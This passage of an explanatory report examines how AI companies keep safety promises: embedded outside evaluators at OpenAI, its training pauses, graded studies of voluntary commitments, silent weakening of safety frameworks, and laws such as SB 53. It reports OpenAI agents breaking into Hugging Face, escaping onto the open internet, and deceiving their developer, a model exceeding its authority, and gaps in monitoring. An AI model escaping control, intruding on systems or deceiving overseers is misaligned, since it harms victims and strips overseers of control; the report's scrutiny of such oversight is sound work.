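Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that those embedded in an AI company shouldn't have other significant business with it.

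OpenAI announced its evaluators 65 days after Altman's promise. In between, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, the evaluators' job will be harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

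OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
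| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment could be valuable because the largest run so far may be the one that OpenAI held back until August 28. But the terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

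The limits on conversations matter because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain what restricted its work. That helps, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These details are from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, who welcomes the program and considers all four groups credible. He objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

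He also noticed that OpenAI presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Those commitments are much less demanding than the promise. OpenAI may intend the short assessments as a first step, and Transluce expects a longer assessment in early 2027.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the harsher argument that a company shouldn't have the final say on who investigates it and whom they may interview. The investigation of the July break-in supports part of this criticism. The three outside researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than people. Limited access is still better than none, since the researchers found things that OpenAI hadn't reported.

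### Commitments or accidents

OpenAI says it paused in the summer to honor its commitment to slow or stop development when the risk is unacceptable. In a post about its research, it writes that after the break-in "we put this commitment into action". Another reading is that an accident and the outcry over it forced OpenAI to pause when its commitments had not.

The accident explains the first pause better. OpenAI's existing monitoring didn't cover all the training and testing in which models used tools, and the company said in August that it had to go beyond its Preparedness Framework. The rules in force before July had therefore allowed the work that OpenAI then stopped. NPR reported that agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and any company would interrupt its work to repair that.

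An earlier incident also suggests that concern for publicity may have influenced OpenAI's decisions. Researchers found that a group of agents, probably OpenAI's, had got onto the open internet from May onward. They think OpenAI knew and kept quiet, and OpenAI did not answer NPR's questions about it. OpenAI gave two reasons for its summer pauses, and neither was the May escape. The July incident did more damage, which could by itself explain why OpenAI treated the two differently, but it also had a victim that could make it public.

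Public pressure explains what followed in September better than it explains the summer pause. OpenAI published the details of the pause on August 18, after the two weeks had ended, although thezvi notes that Altman had mentioned a partial halt on a podcast in July. A company that paused mainly for show would probably have publicized it more. In September, the promise of outside evaluators and the delayed share sale came four days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 150 million views.

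Some evidence also supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI slowed Astra on August 7 after tests suggested the model might reach the Critical threshold, which the company had written down long before. The company says Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI added monitoring for Astra that it did not require for other models. The written commitment seems to have changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have applied it as strictly without the break-in three weeks earlier.

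OpenAI had also once stopped using a model internally because of its behavior, and it restored limited access several weeks before telling the public, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Because the public didn't know about the pause, nobody outside the company could have pressed for it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview likewise began months before the break-in. Both companies can evidently hold a model back without a scandal, though in neither case did they stop training their most capable models.

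OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra fits both readings. Internal tests found that the model exceeded its authority, and OpenAI withheld it before any customer could have an accident with it. But the news came eight days after the September escape, when regulators were already investigating the company. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Knowingly releasing such a model would have been legally risky as well as dangerous. To tell the two readings apart, we would need a case in which OpenAI gave up a profitable model without outside scrutiny, which would be hard for outsiders to find.

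The way the pauses ended is another reason for doubt. OpenAI wrote the security rules for its largest run while the run was on hold, and it alone decided when it had met them. In September, it also chose the repairs and judged the results itself. A company under pressure from rivals has an incentive to set a standard it can meet soon. Anthropic's 2023 pledge addressed this by setting in advance the conditions for ending a pause, but Anthropic withdrew the pledge five months before the first of these pauses began.

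## How often companies keep safety promises, and what enforces them

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often AI companies keep their safety promises. Several groups have tried to measure this by applying the same method to many companies. They mostly graded documents, because outsiders can read a company's policies but rarely see it make a decision. It therefore matters whether a study measures what a company has published, what its policies say or what it has done.

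### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Two of the researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

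The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 22.9%, and on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with 34.4%. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

The abstract gives a different average for protecting weights, 17%. The difference comes from the data company Palantir, which the paper lists among the companies with no points for weight security but gives full marks in the detailed results. In a sample this small, one company's score can move the average by six points.

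Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published themselves by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. A company with excellent but secret security would get no points for it, so 53.3% is not the share of promises kept. Companies could fairly object that they never promised to publish most of this information, and that describing their security might help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept both objections but think companies could disclose more without harming themselves. For each question about security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

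Anthropic's 24 points out of 30 came from these sources:

| Commitment | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | Anthropic made no such models, so it passed by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Reports on its models |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | Membership of two groups, and early access to models for a government institute |
| Testing for dangers | 3 of 3 | Descriptions of its tests |
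| Outside reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | Rewards for people who find them |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | Descriptions of its security |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | Safety research, and reporting child abuse material |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. It earned one of its points for protecting weights because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a program to detect insiders who might steal a model. The graders didn't need to know whether the program worked, or whether Anthropic had ever changed a decision because of it, so a company that wrote the same sentence and did nothing would have earned the same point.

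Some of the other points reflect companies' conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic earned one by giving the American government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before their release. But it would have earned that point even if the institute's findings had never delayed a model.

Companies sometimes judged their own promise-keeping more generously than the graders did. Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The graders counted that as public reporting and gave points for sharing only when a company shared something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for finding security flaws, but it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems, so it got no point.

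The graders could be lenient too. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The promise that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework is easier to check. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies made the promise at the time and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 (60%) have kept it by publishing a framework, though some may have missed the deadline of early 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

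The companies also made a much harder promise. Each agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the company's own thresholds, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields. Counting how many companies kept this promise would require knowing which models came close to a threshold and what the company then did, which METR's count of published frameworks doesn't cover.

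The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also records how far companies have put their frameworks into practice. Two years after Seoul, it lists Anthropic's as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. But Anthropic's rating is based on what the company said in a survey, so a company that describes its work confidently may look better than one that is more candid about what is missing.

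### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For its index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents.

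The index considers whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their models, how good their safety frameworks are, how their models do on safety tests and how they responded to accidents. This is broader than the White House study, but an overall grade can hide large differences between areas. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for its preparations for AGI, where no company did better.

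Companies also earn credit under some headings for agreeing or cooperating with the institute, for example by completing the survey or endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organized. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely, and a company that disagrees with such a ban may still be careful.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its grades also use evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the training pauses began, so they leave out the year's best evidence of how companies behave.

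The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

### Promises that change between versions

A company can keep every promise in its current framework if it removes the difficult ones first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of stated policy, looks for such changes by comparing successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. It also checks whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision.

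Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where companies had published an account of their changes, they did not clearly identify 64% of the significant ones. That figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed counts as identifying the change.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
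|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

Google said that version 3.0 of its framework sharpened its definitions of dangerous abilities, but at least one became vaguer. In the earlier version, the threshold for AI research included an example of a substantial speed-up, which was doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI had committed to continue giving governments and outside researchers access, but it later made this optional without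 mentioning it in its 12-item list of changes.

The 75% figure may overstate the trend because it leaves out new commitments. If the 173 additions count as improvements, about 48% of all the changes weakened a framework. That
 probably understates the weakening, since a vague new promise doesn't make up for the loss of a firm one. Zhu also counted changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect but weakened it in another as weakenings, though excluding them lowers the 75% only to 70%.

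The coding is another weakness. AI models made by Anthropic helped with the first round and performed the later checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much more on whether a commitment had become weaker, so the finding about weakened commitments is more reliable than the exact share of unannounced changes.

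Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of the seven revisions to its safety policy, but not for the one that removed its pledge to pause.

### What the law can punish

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, changed this for companies that train very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

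| Rule | Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Largest fine | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | None known |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Only if the company also breaks its duties under the law | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
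| Voluntary outside audits | No | None | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | None | None |

California's largest fine, $1 million per violation, is small for these companies. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft about that much every 13 minutes. A company could therefore pay the fine for a single violation and still gain from an early release. Several violations would cost more, though, and a finding against the company could damage its reputation or help people who sue it. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could have larger consequences, but its accusations are not yet proven.

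The European Union can impose harsher penalties. A company with yearly revenue of $100 billion could face a fine of up to $3 billion, and the European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, so it has had little time to use that power.

Europe's code of practice for these models is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to write and follow a safety framework, and signing gives them a recognized way to show that they are obeying the law. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still obey the law and show by other means that it does.

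All three laws have the same difficulty, which is that companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them. Suppose Larkfield wants to cut its promised eight weeks of outside testing to three. If it breaks the promise, California can fine it. But if Larkfield first changes its framework to require only three weeks, it can release the model without breaking it. SB 53 then requires Larkfield to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the European code, Larkfield would have to send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days and explain how and why it had changed. The European regulator could still decide that three weeks was too little to meet the law's own requirements.

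Penalties might encourage companies to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. Lawyers advising a company on its next framework now have a reason to remove firm deadlines and numbers. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason. Anthropic has a separate document for meeting its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

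Zhu proposes that the law should make companies list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Larkfield could still shorten its tests under such a law, but customers and regulators would find out more easily.

### Finding out about a broken promise

Regulators can only punish violations they know about. California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code allows two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity.

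These duties add to voluntary policies, since OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. But the American definition of an incident is narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in under these rules if the agents had not deceived it.

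Employees may know about a broken promise long before a regulator does, and SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic dangers. According to the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for handling such reports. The experts thought several companies treated critics worse than their policies suggested. They particularly faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it.

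Outside auditors could find broken promises too. The experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Some companies pay their testers, and OpenAI reported that its staff were already using a model widely before outside testing finished. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in the autumn may improve on this, but they can't fine anyone. Auditors may also miss promises that a company has already removed, unless they compare the current framework with earlier versions.

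Under the White House accord, an independent auditor or evaluator gives outsiders a better chance of checking companies' promises than they had with the 2023 commitments, which the White House set up no way to monitor. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments define what counts as keeping them, fit each company's business and require regular public reports. Without such reports, the public may not learn whether a company kept to the accord.

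### The goal, company size, law and public pressure

None of these studies isolates how the goal of reaching AGI first and safely affects a company's behavior. In the White House study, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all openly said they wanted to build AGI, scored above average. The goal may make companies more careful, but these three also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Members have more reason to publish safety documents because the commitments were written with models like theirs in mind. Large companies can also hire more people to write the documents, but size isn't enough by itself. Apple came last, though it had signed only five months before the study's cutoff, while the others had had more than 15.

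The law's effect is just as hard to determine. In the five revisions that Zhu dates after SB 53 took effect, companies did not clearly identify 67% of significant changes, compared with 60% in the three earlier revisions. This gives no sign of improvement, but the two groups involve different companies, so it doesn't show that the law made disclosure worse. The effect of public pressure is also hard to measure because every company in the index receives a public grade, which leaves no ungraded group for comparison.

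Microsoft comes closest to a natural experiment on how the goal of AGI affects a company's promises, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI until October 2025. It published its first framework before then and a new one in 2026. The new one weakened, removed or moved more commitments than it strengthened. Microsoft's pursuit of AGI could explain these changes, but SB 53 could explain them just as well, because it took effect less than two months after the company announced its superintelligence team.
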